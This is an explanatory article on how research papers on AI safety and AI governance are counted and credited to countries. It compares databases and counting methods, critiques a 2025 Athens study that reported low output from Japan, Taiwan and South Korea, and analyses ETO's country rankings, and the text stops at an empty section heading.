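# Which countries publish research on AI safety and AI governance, and why some advanced economies publish little

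## How research papers are counted and assigned to countries

Universities, companies and public institutes in many countries publish research on how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm and on how governments should regulate it. Analysts compare these countries by counting their papers, a method from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, their authors and their citations. Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) counted papers on AI law and on human-level AI for *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, a working paper from Athens, and found surprisingly few from Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. How much such a finding reveals about the countries themselves depends on what analysts count and how they count it, and two careful teams can rank the same countries differently using the same papers.

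### The fields

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Its topics range from robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs are unusual or have been tampered with) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) to the loss of human control over advanced systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a fairly typical paper, reviews 112 earlier studies and sets out a method for building safety cases for AI. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough to use.

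AI governance research deals with the laws, institutions, standards and policies that steer how people build and use AI. The Athens paper is an example because, besides counting papers, Koundouri and colleagues compared official AI documents from eleven countries, the European Union and several international organisations, and measured how often words such as "risk", "privacy" and "liability" occur in them.

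AI law is the part of governance research that deals with legislation and legal rules. (It is also the name of one of the two datasets in the Athens study.) *The state of AI and intellectual property* (2026), for instance, maps the scholarship on AI, copyright and patents, and concludes that there is still no legal consensus despite the EU's AI Act and guidelines from the US Copyright Office.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with general cognitive abilities comparable to or beyond those of humans. The term refers to a kind of system, while the other terms refer to kinds of research, so papers about AGI cover a mix of subjects. A typical one might propose a test for how general a system's abilities are. Others discuss how to control AGI or which rules it would need, and could equally well count as safety or governance research.

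In practice, the borders are blurry and differ between datasets. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), deliberately defines AI safety research broadly, as work that helps AI systems do their job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes research on explainability and unwanted bias as well as alignment with human values. It excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, and public-policy research is less likely to qualify even when it discusses AI safety. The Athens paper would probably not meet ETO's definition.

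In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) defines AI safety much more narrowly, as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Silva classifies discrimination as AI ethics and the robustness of ordinary models as reliability. A paper on racial bias in credit scoring therefore counts as AI safety research in ETO's dataset but as AI ethics in Silva's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, uses the label "responsible AI", which covers fairness, transparency and security, as well as the privacy research that ETO mostly excludes.

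These differences affect the totals. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Silva found 2,182 AI safety papers among 69,290 papers at ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025. Some of the gap exists because Silva looked only at conferences, but a good part of what ETO counts would not meet Silva's definition wherever it was published.

### Choosing a database and selecting papers

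A count begins with a database of publications. Four come up again and again:

- OpenAlex is a free catalogue run by a nonprofit, and by OpenAlex's own figures it lists 474 million scholarly works. Both the Athens team and Stanford HAI took their country counts from it.
- Scopus is a commercial database from the publisher Elsevier, with more than 100 million journal, book and conference records according to *Overview of Scopus Custom Data* (2026). An independent board reviews and selects the content, as *Scopus Content* explains.
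- Web of Science is another selective commercial index, which Stanford HAI used to track AI papers in the natural sciences.
- The Merged Academic Corpus combines OpenAlex with four other sources. ETO's *Documentation* for it gives a size of over 280 million articles. Licensing rules keep the raw data private.

None of these data sources is complete, and the gaps differ by language and type of document. They also lag behind publication. ETO warns that its figures for the most recent two years may be materially incomplete, so an apparent drop at the end of a chart is often not a real decline.

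The next step is to pick out the relevant papers, and the easiest way is a keyword search. For its count of responsible AI papers, Stanford HAI searched six conferences for terms such as "algorithmic fairness", "red teaming" and "safety". Such terms also match many irrelevant papers ("bias" is also an ordinary statistical term), so people checked the most ambiguous matches and a language model checked the rest. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a similar two-step filter, in which a language model checked each match from a search for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords.

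ETO instead trained a classifier, a statistical model that sorts papers into relevant and irrelevant. Its staff first read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one by hand. The task was hard even for people. When other CSET researchers independently marked 256 articles, the readers agreed 75% of the time. The team then wrote 83 rough sorting rules, most of them keyword matches, used these to label thousands more articles, and trained the model on the result.

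ETO reports a precision of 73.1% (the share of flagged articles that are about AI safety, according to the human labels) and a recall of 79.8% (the share of AI safety articles that the model flags). If there were 1,000 AI safety articles, the model would correctly flag 798 and mistakenly flag about 294 others, for a total of 1,092. That total is only 9% too high because the missed articles partly offset the mistakenly flagged ones, but more than a quarter of the articles in it aren't about AI safety. The error could well be larger across the whole corpus, since ETO drew its hand-labeled articles from a pool it had already selected as likely to concern safety.

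Errors of this kind have little effect on comparisons between countries if they affect all countries equally. They would distort a ranking if, for example, the model more often missed papers on the topics that Korean researchers concentrate on. ETO's accuracy figures are for all countries combined, so they don't show whether this happens.

Selecting papers by hand is slower but gives cleaner results. For *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) searched several databases for work on AI bias, followed up citations, and screened the candidates manually, ending up with 692 papers. Manual screening would be impractical for ETO's 45,000 papers.

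### From affiliation to country

A paper's country is based on its authors' affiliations, the organisations they name under the title. For each author, ETO's software matches the printed affiliation to an entry in a public registry of research organisations and takes the country from that entry. If the registry has no entry, another model estimates the country.

A paper counts for the country where its author's institution is located, regardless of the author's nationality. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the public dashboard for these figures, gives the example of a professor born and raised in Chicago who moves from Texas to the University of Tokyo. Her new papers count for Japan, while her earlier ones still count for the United States. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) follows the same rule for AI papers in general. Country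 counts therefore measure the work done at a country's institutions, and a country whose AI safety researchers tend to emigrate will appear to have produced few of them.

In its analysis of the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, Stanford HAI assigned organisations to the country of their headquarters, so a paper from an American company's laboratory in Tokyo would count for the United States. ETO defines a country as any place with its own code in the international standard ISO 3166-1. Taiwan and Hong Kong both have one, although ETO cautions that such territories do not always appear separately in its data.

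Affiliations are often missing. In the Merged Academic Corpus, 21% of articles have no author data, and 28% of the distinct organisations have no country, though many of these are presumably small, so they may affect a smaller share of papers. Stanford HAI files papers without affiliations under "Unknown". ETO keeps them in the world total but can't credit them to any country, which slightly lowers every country's share. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that the current figures for 2019–2024 use more accurate affiliation records. Such improvements can change a country's count between editions even if its researchers have published nothing new.

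### Full, fractional and first-author counting

Many papers have authors in several countries, and analysts count these papers in three main ways. Under full counting, a paper counts once for every country listed in its authors' affiliations, however many authors each country has. Fractional counting divides one paper among its countries so that the shares add up to one, usually in proportion to the number of authors from each country. First-author counting assigns the whole paper to the country of the first-listed author.

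An invented example shows how much this matters. Take three papers, with the authors' countries in the order in which the names appear:

| Paper | Authors' countries |
|---|---|
| A | Japan, US |
| B | Japan, China, China, US |
| C | China, China, China, US |

The three methods give these scores:

| Country | Full | Fractional | First-author |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 3 | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.00 | 0 |
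| China | 2 | 1/2 + 3/4 = 1.25 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75 | 2 |
| Sum | 7 | 3.00 | 3 |

The United States leads under full counting because it has one author on every paper. China leads under fractional counting because it supplied half of the ten authors, and Japan leads under first-author counting. Some analysts use a different form of fractional counting that splits credit for each paper equally among its countries, however many authors each has. Under that rule, the United States leads with 1.33, while China and Japan tie at 0.83.

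The choice of counting method can change how countries rank. Of the 692 papers on AI bias that Shrestha and colleagues examined, 79 had at least one author in the United Kingdom and 60 had at least one in China. Counting only first authors reverses the order, with 51 papers for China and 47 for the United Kingdom. This suggests that researchers in the United Kingdom took part in more of the papers but led fewer of them, though first authorship is only a rough sign of leadership. In computer science the first author has usually done most of the work, but in some other fields authors list their names alphabetically.

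Specialists in bibliometrics have argued about these methods for decades, and many prefer fractional counting. The case for it is strongest when measuring citations. International papers tend to attract more citations than domestic ones, and full counting gives each partner country full credit for them, which raises every country's score. *Ranking national research systems by citation indicators* (Aksnes, Schneider and Gunnarsson, 2012) compared the two methods for 23 countries and found that every country's relative citation score was lower under fractional counting. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) argues that full counting cannot give properly normalised results when the comparison spans several scientific fields.

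The big AI datasets still use full counting, which is a simple and reasonable way to measure how many papers each country contributed to. But the national counts add up to more than the number of papers (seven from three, in the example). ETO's "global share" is the percentage of articles with at least one author in the country, so the shares of all countries can add up to more than 100%. Full counting also favours countries whose researchers often write with foreign colleagues, because a country gets one point for a paper whether all of its authors work there or only one does.

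### Share of effort

Large countries publish more of almost everything, so a raw count partly measures size. One remedy is to divide a country's AI safety papers by all its AI papers. The result is its share of effort. Suppose one country publishes 50,000 AI papers, of which 1,000 concern safety, and another publishes 4,000, of which 200 do. The first is ahead five to one on the raw count, yet its share of effort is 2% against 5% for the second. (Dividing such a share by the same share for the whole world gives the specialisation index, a measure of whether a country publishes more or less on safety than its AI output would suggest.)

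Ratios are comparable only if they cover the same years, because the field is growing so fast. Silva calculated the same kind of ratio for ten conferences and found that safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. A country with 2% of its papers on safety would have had four times the conferences' share in 2020 but less than a third of it in 2025.

A country's count of safety papers and its total count of AI papers should also come from the same source. ETO looks for AI papers in every discipline, so it can count a radiology paper that uses a neural network. Stanford HAI starts from computer science publications alone. For a country that does a lot of applied AI research in its hospitals and factories, the same safety papers could therefore be a low share of ETO's total and a noticeably higher share of Stanford HAI's.

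## The 2025 study that found few papers from Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

The Athens study compared countries' total papers without adjusting for a country's size or its overall output of AI papers. The paper is mostly about policy, and Koundouri and colleagues give one sentence of their results to the surprisingly low output of Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, then return to Japan alone in the discussion. The finding appears in neither the abstract nor the conclusions. It is also missing from *Prof. Phoebe Koundouri Speaks at ACM Session on AI for Sustainable Development*, an account on Phoebe Koundouri's website of her talk about the study at a UN conference on development finance in July 2025.

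Koundouri and colleagues released the paper on 26 May 2025 in a working paper series of the Athens University of Economics and Business. The economics catalogue IDEAS lists only a first version, and no journal appears to have published a later one. The working paper leaves out details of its method, some of which a journal version would probably have included.

### Design

Half of the study covers policy documents. The team chose countries whose official AI documents were freely available online. It included Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan, so this half doesn't help explain the low counts for those two. None of the documents contains the term AGI. Among the ten countries in the word-frequency table, Japan's documents used "safe" least often, at 0.035% of all words, compared with 0.513% for the United Kingdom. These figures are a poor basis for comparing countries because the documents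 are of such different kinds. India's include a national strategy from 2018, Japan's include a bill to promote AI research and use, and the American ones are memoranda on how federal agencies should buy and use AI.

For the other half, Koundouri and colleagues took two datasets from OpenAlex covering 1980 to 2025, one of 1,639 papers on AI law and one of 1,015 papers on AGI. They looked at which keywords occur together, how the number of papers grew, and which countries the papers came from. They present the country results in network diagrams, which link countries whose researchers wrote papers together, and in world maps, which group countries by number of papers.

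The team doesn't report its search terms, whether it used full or fractional counting, or the number of papers for each country. The subject of the AI law dataset is also a little unclear. The team describes it as "AI in legislation", which covers laws that regulate AI but could also cover software that uses AI to search or organise laws. The bibliography includes one such paper, on using a language model to turn Italian legislation into a structured database. If the search picked up many papers like this, the AI law count partly measures research on legal technology.

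### Findings

The United States published the most papers on both AGI and AI law. China had many recent papers on AGI, and Russia and China followed closely behind the United States in AI law. When the team combined its maps of the two fields, the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom had the highest output in both. Output was low in Africa, most of South America, South-East Asia and Central Europe.

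Koundouri and colleagues write that, "contrary to expectations", some countries known for advanced technology had "remarkably low output in both domains". They name Japan, Taiwan and South Korea as examples, so there may be others. In the discussion they add that Japan falls in the lowest class for AI law although it is "also leading AI research", but they explain neither finding.

The team describes South Korea's output as "remarkably low", but in the paragraph just before, it lists the country as an emerging "hotspot" for AGI papers, along with South Africa, Saudi Arabia, Sweden, Finland, Turkey, Norway and India. The evidence for the hotspots is a network diagram of the countries with the most AGI papers, which makes "remarkably low" even harder to understand. Both statements could be true if "emerging" means that South Korea's papers are mostly recent. The diagram counts papers from 1980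 on, so a country that started late could be growing fast and still have a low total. But researchers everywhere published little on AGI before 2015, so missing the early decades can't have lowered South Korea's total much.

Annual output in both fields rose steeply after 2015, and especially after 2020. The team fitted polynomial curves to the ten yearly totals from 2015 to 2024, using a fifth-degree polynomial for AI law and a fourth-degree one for AGI. R², the share of the variation between years that the curve reproduces, is 98.5% for AI law and 99.7% for AGI. A high R² is easy to get here because a fifth-degree polynomial has six adjustable coefficients to fit only ten totals, and a ninth-degree one would pass exactly through any ten. Such curves also predict future output poorly, because they tend to shoot up or down just beyond the last data point.

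The team concludes from the slopes of the curves that the literature on AI law is growing faster than the literature on AGI, and takes this as a hopeful sign that legislation can keep up. But the slope measures how many papers a field adds per year, which favours the larger field. If one field grows from 100 papers a year to 200 while another grows from 60 to 120, both have doubled, but the first has the steeper slope. The AI law dataset is about 60% larger than the AGI dataset, a gap that depends on search terms the team doesn't report. Even if the literature on AI law is growing faster, that is fairly weak evidence that legislators will be ready for AGI.

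### Weaknesses of the country counts

The two datasets together hold 2,654 papers for the whole world over 45 years, which leaves few for any one country. ETO counted 57,389 AI articles of all kinds with at least one author in Japan from 2019 to 2024, about 3% of the world total. The same share of the Athens datasets would be about 49 papers on AI law and 30 on AGI.

Counts this small vary by chance. If papers appeared independently, a count would typically vary by about its square root, so a country that averages 30 papers would often have between 25 and 35, and occasionally near 20 or 40. The actual variation is larger because papers don't appear independently, since one busy research group or one special issue of a journal can produce ten at once.

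Sorting countries into classes loses more information. Suppose the United States had 300 papers on AI law and the map had five classes, each spanning 60 papers. A country with 49 papers would have the same colour as a country with one. Japan could publish as much as its share of AI research predicts and still be in the lowest class. If the map-maker instead put a fifth of all countries in each class, being in the lowest class would be a much worse result. Koundouri and colleagues don't explain how they drew the boundaries, so their remark about Japan could mean that it published a moderate number of papers or almost none.

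The maps also don't adjust for population. The United States has about 340 million people and Taiwan about 23 million. If both published the same number of papers per person, Taiwan would have roughly a fifteenth of the American total and would look very pale on a world map.

The AGI dataset also depends on what counts as AGI. The team acknowledges that the term has no consistent working definition and that the study doesn't deal with this. *Forecasting Artificial General Intelligence for Sustainable Development Goals* (2025), published in the journal *Sustainability* that August, gives an idea of how much the total can vary. Its search of titles and abstracts in Dimensions, another large publication database, used eleven terms, including "strong AI", "human-like AI" and "machine superintelligence". It returned 2,545 papers from 2015 onward, about two and a half times the Athens total from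 a much shorter period.

Some of that difference must come from the choice of database and some from the search terms. "Human-like AI" presumably also matches papers about natural-sounding chatbots, whose authors may have no interest in AGI. The researchers then narrowed the results to 191 papers that also concern the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and identified India, Pakistan and Costa Rica as emerging contributors. Of these, only India is also a hotspot in the Athens study. The two samples cover different subjects, so they needn't agree, but a country can count as "emerging" with only a few papers when the sample has 191 for the whole world.

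Koundouri and colleagues say that relying on a single database is an important limitation that may affect how well the data represent particular countries. They recommend that later studies use several databases and a standard definition of AGI. Those changes would not settle the question about Japan, Taiwan and South Korea unless the studies also included a table of national counts.

### The argument behind the surprise

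The sentence about low output gives only one reason for surprise, which is that these countries are well known for their advanced technology. The rest of the reasoning is in the introduction. There Koundouri and colleagues call it "plausible to assume" that researchers in a country will publish more papers the more developed AI and AGI are there, and the more interest society takes in them. Put together, the argument looks something like this:

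1. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea are strong in the relevant technology.
2. Technological strength and public interest lead a country's researchers to publish on AI law and AGI.
3. The counts capture what these researchers publish.
4. The counts for Japan, Taiwan and South Korea are low.

So there is something about these countries that needs explaining.

This reconstruction of the argument is slightly generous, because the team doesn't set out the steps in order or defend each one. Separating the steps is still useful, since different evidence bears on each. If the counts miss a lot of papers, the research exists and the maps are wrong. If technological strength doesn't generally lead to such papers, the maps may be right, but there was no good reason to expect more papers from Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.

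The introduction assumes that Japan, Taiwan and South Korea are strong in the development of AI and AGI. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, South Korea is a leading producer of memory chips, and Japan is a major maker of industrial robots. The assumption would be false if evidence showed that the three economies are strong mainly in hardware and manufacturing like this, and much less so in building AI systems.

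For Japan, the team makes the narrower claim that the country leads in AI research. In ETO's count of AI articles, Japan comes sixth, after China, the United States, India, the United Kingdom and Germany, and its annual output grew by 14% between 2019 and 2024. South Korea comes just behind with 47,772 articles, but its output grew by 87%. Whether sixth place, with about 3% of the world's articles, counts as leading depends on how one defines the term. Publication counts are also only one measure of strength in AI, and a country could rank higher or lower on the quality of its models or on how widely its companies use them.

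The team's stated assumption is that countries with advanced technology and strong public interest will produce many papers. But the team mentions only technology when it expresses surprise at the low numbers, and the study doesn't directly measure how interested people in Japan, Taiwan or South Korea are in AGI or AI law. If interest were low in one of these countries, the assumption would not predict many papers from it, however advanced its technology.

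Koundouri and colleagues' reasoning also risks being circular. They treat papers as a sign of how concerned a country is about AI, at least among its researchers, but they also expect a country whose society is more interested to publish more papers. If papers are the only evidence of interest, a country with few papers simply counts as having little interest, and its low output is no longer surprising. Showing that the output is surprisingly low requires a separate measure of interest, such as opinion polls.

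A country's strength in AI may also be a poor predictor of how many papers it publishes. The people who design chips or train models are mostly not the people who write about liability law, so a country can have many engineers but few people writing about the law. Plotting the number of papers against a measure of AI strength for all countries would test this, but the study doesn't do so. The low counts for Japan, Taiwan and South Korea would be unremarkable if the points were widely scattered, but anomalous if the points lay close to the trend line everywhere except in East Asia.

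The counts could miss papers that OpenAlex doesn't list, lists without a country, or lists under a Japanese or Korean title that English search terms don't match. Older records often lack a country. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026), a study of how the war in Ukraine has affected research, found no country information for 60% to 64% of OpenAlex works from each year between 2000 and 2005. Most of the Athens papers are much more recent, so we can't assume that figure applies to them. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025), which examines papers from China, also warns that missing information about institutions may make some countries' output look smaller than it is.

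Missing papers would refute the premise, though, only if the gaps were noticeably larger for Japan, Taiwan and South Korea than for the countries that rank above them.

Whether the counts for Japan, Taiwan and South Korea are low depends on the comparison. Almost every country has a low count next to the United States, so the team's surprise would need support from a comparison with countries of similar population, wealth or AI output. If Japan published about as much on AI law as other countries with 3% of the world's AI papers, its place in the lowest class would be a result of how the map groups countries. The premise would hold if the three economies published much less than such countries, by a wider margin than chance could produce in samples this small.

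The answer could easily differ between the three, or between the two fields. The team describes South Korea as an AGI hotspot, which makes "remarkably low" doubtful for its AGI research but leaves its output on AI law an open question. Taiwan is the hardest to assess from the study because the team mentions it only once.

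## Which countries lead, and by which measure

Among countries that publish a lot about AI, the United States leads in safety research by four measures. Its institutions take part in the most safety papers and the most highly cited ones, supply the most first authors, and devote the largest share of their AI research to safety. They take part in 1.7 times as many safety papers as China's institutions and 1.8 times as many highly cited ones. The share of their AI research devoted to safety is three times China's but only a little above Germany's. The evidence on first authors covers only research on AI bias, where institutions in the United States supply more than six times as many as institutions in China.

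These margins depend on how analysts define the field. In two topics that overlap with AI safety, China comes first.

### Number of papers

The main evidence is *AI safety*, a page of ETO's Research Almanac that covers articles published from 2019 to 2024. The table shows the ten countries with the most articles. The last two columns are ratios of ETO's counts. The highly cited rate is the share of a country's AI safety articles that are highly cited.

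| Country | Safety articles | Share of world total | Highly cited articles | Highly cited rate | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 1,643 | 13.9% | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 916 | 13.5% | 1.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 264 | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 313 | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 100 | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 209 | 14.1% | 3.4% |
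| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 230 | 19.4% | at least 2.9% |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | at most 99 | at most 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 100 | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | at most 99 | at most 10.6% | 1.6% |

Some entries are upper limits because ETO lists only the top ten countries for each measure. France and Japan are missing from the highly cited list, so neither can have more than South Korea, which is tenth with 99. Australia is missing from the list for all AI articles, so its total can't exceed that of France, which is tenth with 40,424.

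The percentages imply a world total of about 56,000 safety articles. The classifier's precision is only 73%, but it is unlikely to have put the wrong country first. For China to lead the United States in correctly flagged articles, a flagged Chinese article would have to be about 1.75 times as likely as a flagged American one to be about safety. That would require precision of roughly 96% for China and 55% for the United States.

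The order of Germany, the United Kingdom and India is much less certain. If 73% of the flagged British articles were genuine but only 69% of the German ones, the United Kingdom would move into third place. India would pass both if 78% of its flagged articles were genuine. Differences of a few points could easily arise, so it is safer to treat the three countries as tied.

The classifier could also favour some countries through the clues it learned from. ETO's *How we define AI safety* mentions publication year as one clue for separating safety papers from unrelated ones. That makes sense for a young field, but a classifier that relies on the year would flag too many recent papers and too few old ones, which would favour countries whose output is mostly recent. Missing abstracts could also cause errors. About half of the records in the whole Merged Academic Corpus have no abstract, according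 to ETO, though the proportion is probably lower for recent AI papers.

A more certain bias comes from language. ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, which excludes papers published entirely in Chinese. Like many other organisations outside China, ETO has also lost the better access to Chinese journals that it had for earlier versions of its corpus. China's 6,772 articles are therefore only the part of its research that is visible in English. Including the rest would narrow the American lead, but these data can't show by how much.

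### Highly cited papers

About 5,600 safety articles over the six years were highly cited, meaning they were among the 10% most cited of their year. Institutions in the United States contributed to 30% of them and institutions in China to 16%.

The American lead here comes almost entirely from publishing more articles. In AI safety, 13.9% of American articles are highly cited, compared with 13.5% of Chinese ones. These rates are effectively equal, since chance alone would often produce a gap this small in samples of this size. The difference is clear across all AI research, where ETO's counts give a highly cited rate of 16.4% for the United States and 13.0% for China.

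Safety articles from the United States average 48.1 citations, against 35.5 for those from China. This comparison puts China at a disadvantage because its output more than quadrupled between 2019 and 2024, so a typical Chinese article has had less time to collect citations. The highly cited rate avoids this problem because it compares each article only with others from the same year.

A small number of famous papers also raise the averages. The highly cited 14% of American safety articles received about two thirds of all citations to such articles, and the proportion for China is nearly the same. Within the highly cited group, American articles average 235 citations and Chinese ones 172. This may mean that the United States produces more of the most heavily cited articles, although the age of the articles would explain some of this gap too.

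Some smaller countries have higher rates than either. Australia's is 19.4%. Singapore's is at least 17.7%, since it has 165 highly cited articles but too few articles overall to make the top ten. Full counting, which favours countries with many international papers, probably raises both figures. India's rate is much lower, with only 100 highly cited articles out of more than 2,300.

Among universities, Carnegie Mellon contributed to the most safety articles (646), ahead of Tsinghua University in Beijing (588). Tsinghua leads all universities in highly cited safety articles, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126, although the United States has more of these articles than any other country.

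### Share of effort

China publishes far more articles about AI than the United States (459,932 against 261,681) but far fewer about AI safety. About 1.5% of China's AI articles concern safety, compared with 1.6% for Japan, 3.9% for Germany, 4.5% for the United States and roughly 3% for the world. Dividing each country's share by the world share gives a specialisation index of about 1.5 for the United States and 0.5 for China.

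The ratio between the two countries may not have changed much in recent years. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported results from ETO's first edition, in which safety accounted for 5% of 172,621 American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1% of Chinese ones. The current figures, 4.52% and 1.47%, would also round to 5% and 1%, so China's apparent rise from a fifth of the American share to a third may only reflect rounding.

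China's share is low partly because of the kind of AI research it does. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that Chinese researchers concentrate more on robotics, and especially computer vision, than American researchers do. Papers on detecting cracks in bridges or tumours in scans add to a country's AI total, but few of them will count as safety research.

The American lead on this measure holds only among the large producers. A small country with one active safety group and little other AI research could easily exceed 4.5%, and ETO doesn't publish the two totals needed to check. Germany is also close enough that differences in the classifier's accuracy could put it ahead.

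### Has the American share really halved?

ETO has published three editions of these figures, starting with ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*. At first sight they show the United States losing half its share of the field in two years. (The first two world totals are ETO's own estimates, and the third follows from its percentages.)

| Period | World total | US share | China's share | US share of highly cited | China's share of highly cited |
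|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

Most of this fall can't be a real change in who does the research. Each period shares five of its six years with the one before, so a sudden drop would require an extraordinary change in a single year. The percentages imply about 12,000 American articles in the first edition, 13,500 in the second and 11,829 in the third. The third edition dropped 2018 and added 2024, so the American total could fall only if researchers in the United States published fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. Yet the third edition reports that their output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024.

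The change from the first edition to the second is also suspicious. The world total rose by about 15,000 articles, but only about 1,500 of those, or one in ten, were American. Until then, the United States had taken part in four in ten. China's share didn't rise to fill the gap, and Europe's fell from 19% to 18%.

Changes to the data probably explain much of this. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes three that came between the second and third editions:

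- ETO removed the records it had taken from Web of Science, which cost it about 7% of its publications. It checked that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields, so this should have lowered the counts but not the shares. A 7% cut would take the American total from 13,500 to about 12,550, which is still above the third edition's figure.
- ETO replaced its method for matching affiliations to organisations and countries. This added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others, and ETO warns that some publication counts went down as a result. If the old data had wrongly credited many articles to the United States, the correction would produce just such a fall.
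- ETO also revised its model of research fields. This probably matters less here, because a different model selects the safety articles.

A change in classifiers may also have affected which articles ETO counts as AI safety research. An article counts only if one classifier flags it as safety research and a separate one flags it as AI research. ETO has rebuilt the AI research classifier on a different language model, though it lists no new safety classifier in its change log.

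Missing affiliations, which lower every country's share, are probably another large part of the explanation. One sign is that China's share of highly cited articles also fell, from 20% to 16%, while its output was growing quickly.

A comparison with AI research in general suggests the same thing. The ten leading countries account for 94% of the world's highly cited articles on AI as a whole but only about 73% of those on AI safety. Safety articles probably have no country recorded more often, perhaps because more of them are preprints (papers that authors post online before journal review). Otherwise, smaller countries would have to be remarkably strong in safety to explain the difference. If missing countries are the reason, all the national shares in the current edition are too low, and the American share of effort is probably too low as well.

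The American lead is shrinking, but the drop from 40% to 21% is not a reliable measure of how fast. The current edition applies the same method to every year, and it shows the United States with the slowest growth of the ten largest producers. The number of American articles grew 66% from 2019 to 2024, compared with 109% for France, the next slowest, and 365% for China. These rates imply that the ratio of American to Chinese articles in 2024 was about 36% of its 2019 level.

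### First authors and research on AI bias

Shrestha and colleagues publish first-author counts, which ETO doesn't, for a set of 692 papers on AI bias, nearly all from 2015 or later. The first author was at a US institution on 337 of these papers, or 48.7%. China and the United Kingdom follow with about 50 each, and Germany with 39.

Shrestha and colleagues measured how unequal this distribution is using a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every country has the same number of papers and approaches 1 if one country has them all. They found 0.78 across 52 countries. This understates worldwide inequality because it leaves out countries with no papers. Including all of the roughly 195 countries in the world would raise the coefficient to about 0.94.

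Here, 56% of papers have at least one author in the United States, compared with 21% of the AI safety papers in ETO's data. Some of the difference must come from the subject, and some from the choice of papers, since the team searched the proceedings of a leading conference on fairness in addition to the usual databases. The team also filled gaps in the records by hand, so it will have lost fewer American papers to missing affiliations. It acknowledges that its English-language sources probably miss research from elsewhere, but thinks better coverage probably wouldn't reverse the overall pattern.

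China's share of first authors in the study depends heavily on the topic. It is 17.2% in papers on language models and 17.4% in papers on recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that users see. These two topics account for about three quarters of China's first-authored papers. In general work on fairness, which supplies many of the definitions and tests that researchers use in other areas, China has 1.3% of first authors and the United States has 58.3%. A count restricted to language models would therefore show a much smaller American lead.

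Counting only first authors also changes the results for companies. Among the leading institutions in general fairness research, Google's share falls from 18.6% when all authors are counted to 9.6% when only first authors are, while Carnegie Mellon's rises from 11.1% to 15.8%. Shrestha and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that companies join many projects that universities lead.

The United States has the most papers on AI bias, but its median paper has 13 citations, fewer than the median paper from Canada (21), Austria (19), Spain (17) or the United Kingdom (14). China and India have the lowest medians among the ten countries with the most papers. The team found no significant correlation between a country's number of papers and its median citations, but the test covered just 11 countries, so only a very strong correlation would have been significant. The medians for smaller countries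 are also based on few papers.

### Governance and AGI

The American lead nearly disappears in one dataset on governance. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on the kinds of AI system that the EU's law bans or treats as high-risk, such as systems that manipulate people, identify them by their faces, or assess students and workers. In October 2024, the South Korea-based team searched Web of Science for papers that mention AI, a term for governance or regulation, and a keyword for one of these uses. The search returned 1,048 results, and the team kept 510 after reading titles and abstracts and removing duplicates.

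The study assigned each paper to the country of its corresponding author, who handles correspondence about the paper and often heads the team. The United States has 84 papers, China 76, England 40, Australia 27 and Germany 20. Taiwan is eleventh with 9, while Japan and South Korea are not on the list. Web of Science lists England, Scotland and Wales separately, so the United Kingdom's total would be around 50.

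China's strong result comes largely from papers on education. Education is by far the biggest category, with 186 papers, and the only one in which China leads the United States (35 to 32). In the other categories combined, the United States leads by 61 to 45, with a few papers counted twice.

Some of the education papers may not be about governance. "Self-regulated learning", the educational psychology term for students managing their own studies, is among the most frequent author keywords in the final set. The search word "regulation" probably brought in papers on this subject, and Kim and colleagues evidently didn't remove all of them. The close result between the United States and China therefore partly reflects how much each country publishes about ChatGPT in the classroom.

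There is even less evidence on which countries lead in AGI research. *Forecasting Artificial General Intelligence for Sustainable Development Goals* names the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, China and Australia as the leading countries between 2020 and 2022, and describes India, Singapore and South Korea as becoming more visible afterwards. It shows this in maps and gives no count for each country in the text. It estimates that emerging economies contributed about 12% of the papers from 2023 and 2024. The whole sample has 191 papers, so that is at most about 23.

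The sampling method also favours some countries over others. The researchers kept only papers that a machine-learning filter had linked to the UN's development goals, then removed preprints and anything not in English. These steps would exclude a preprint on how to keep AGI under human control, however influential it was, but could let through a journal article on medical imaging that mentions human-like AI. The study's collaboration network includes a clinical research centre in Shanghai and Gulf Medical University, which suggests that the sample partly reflects research on medical AI.

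### Two borderline papers

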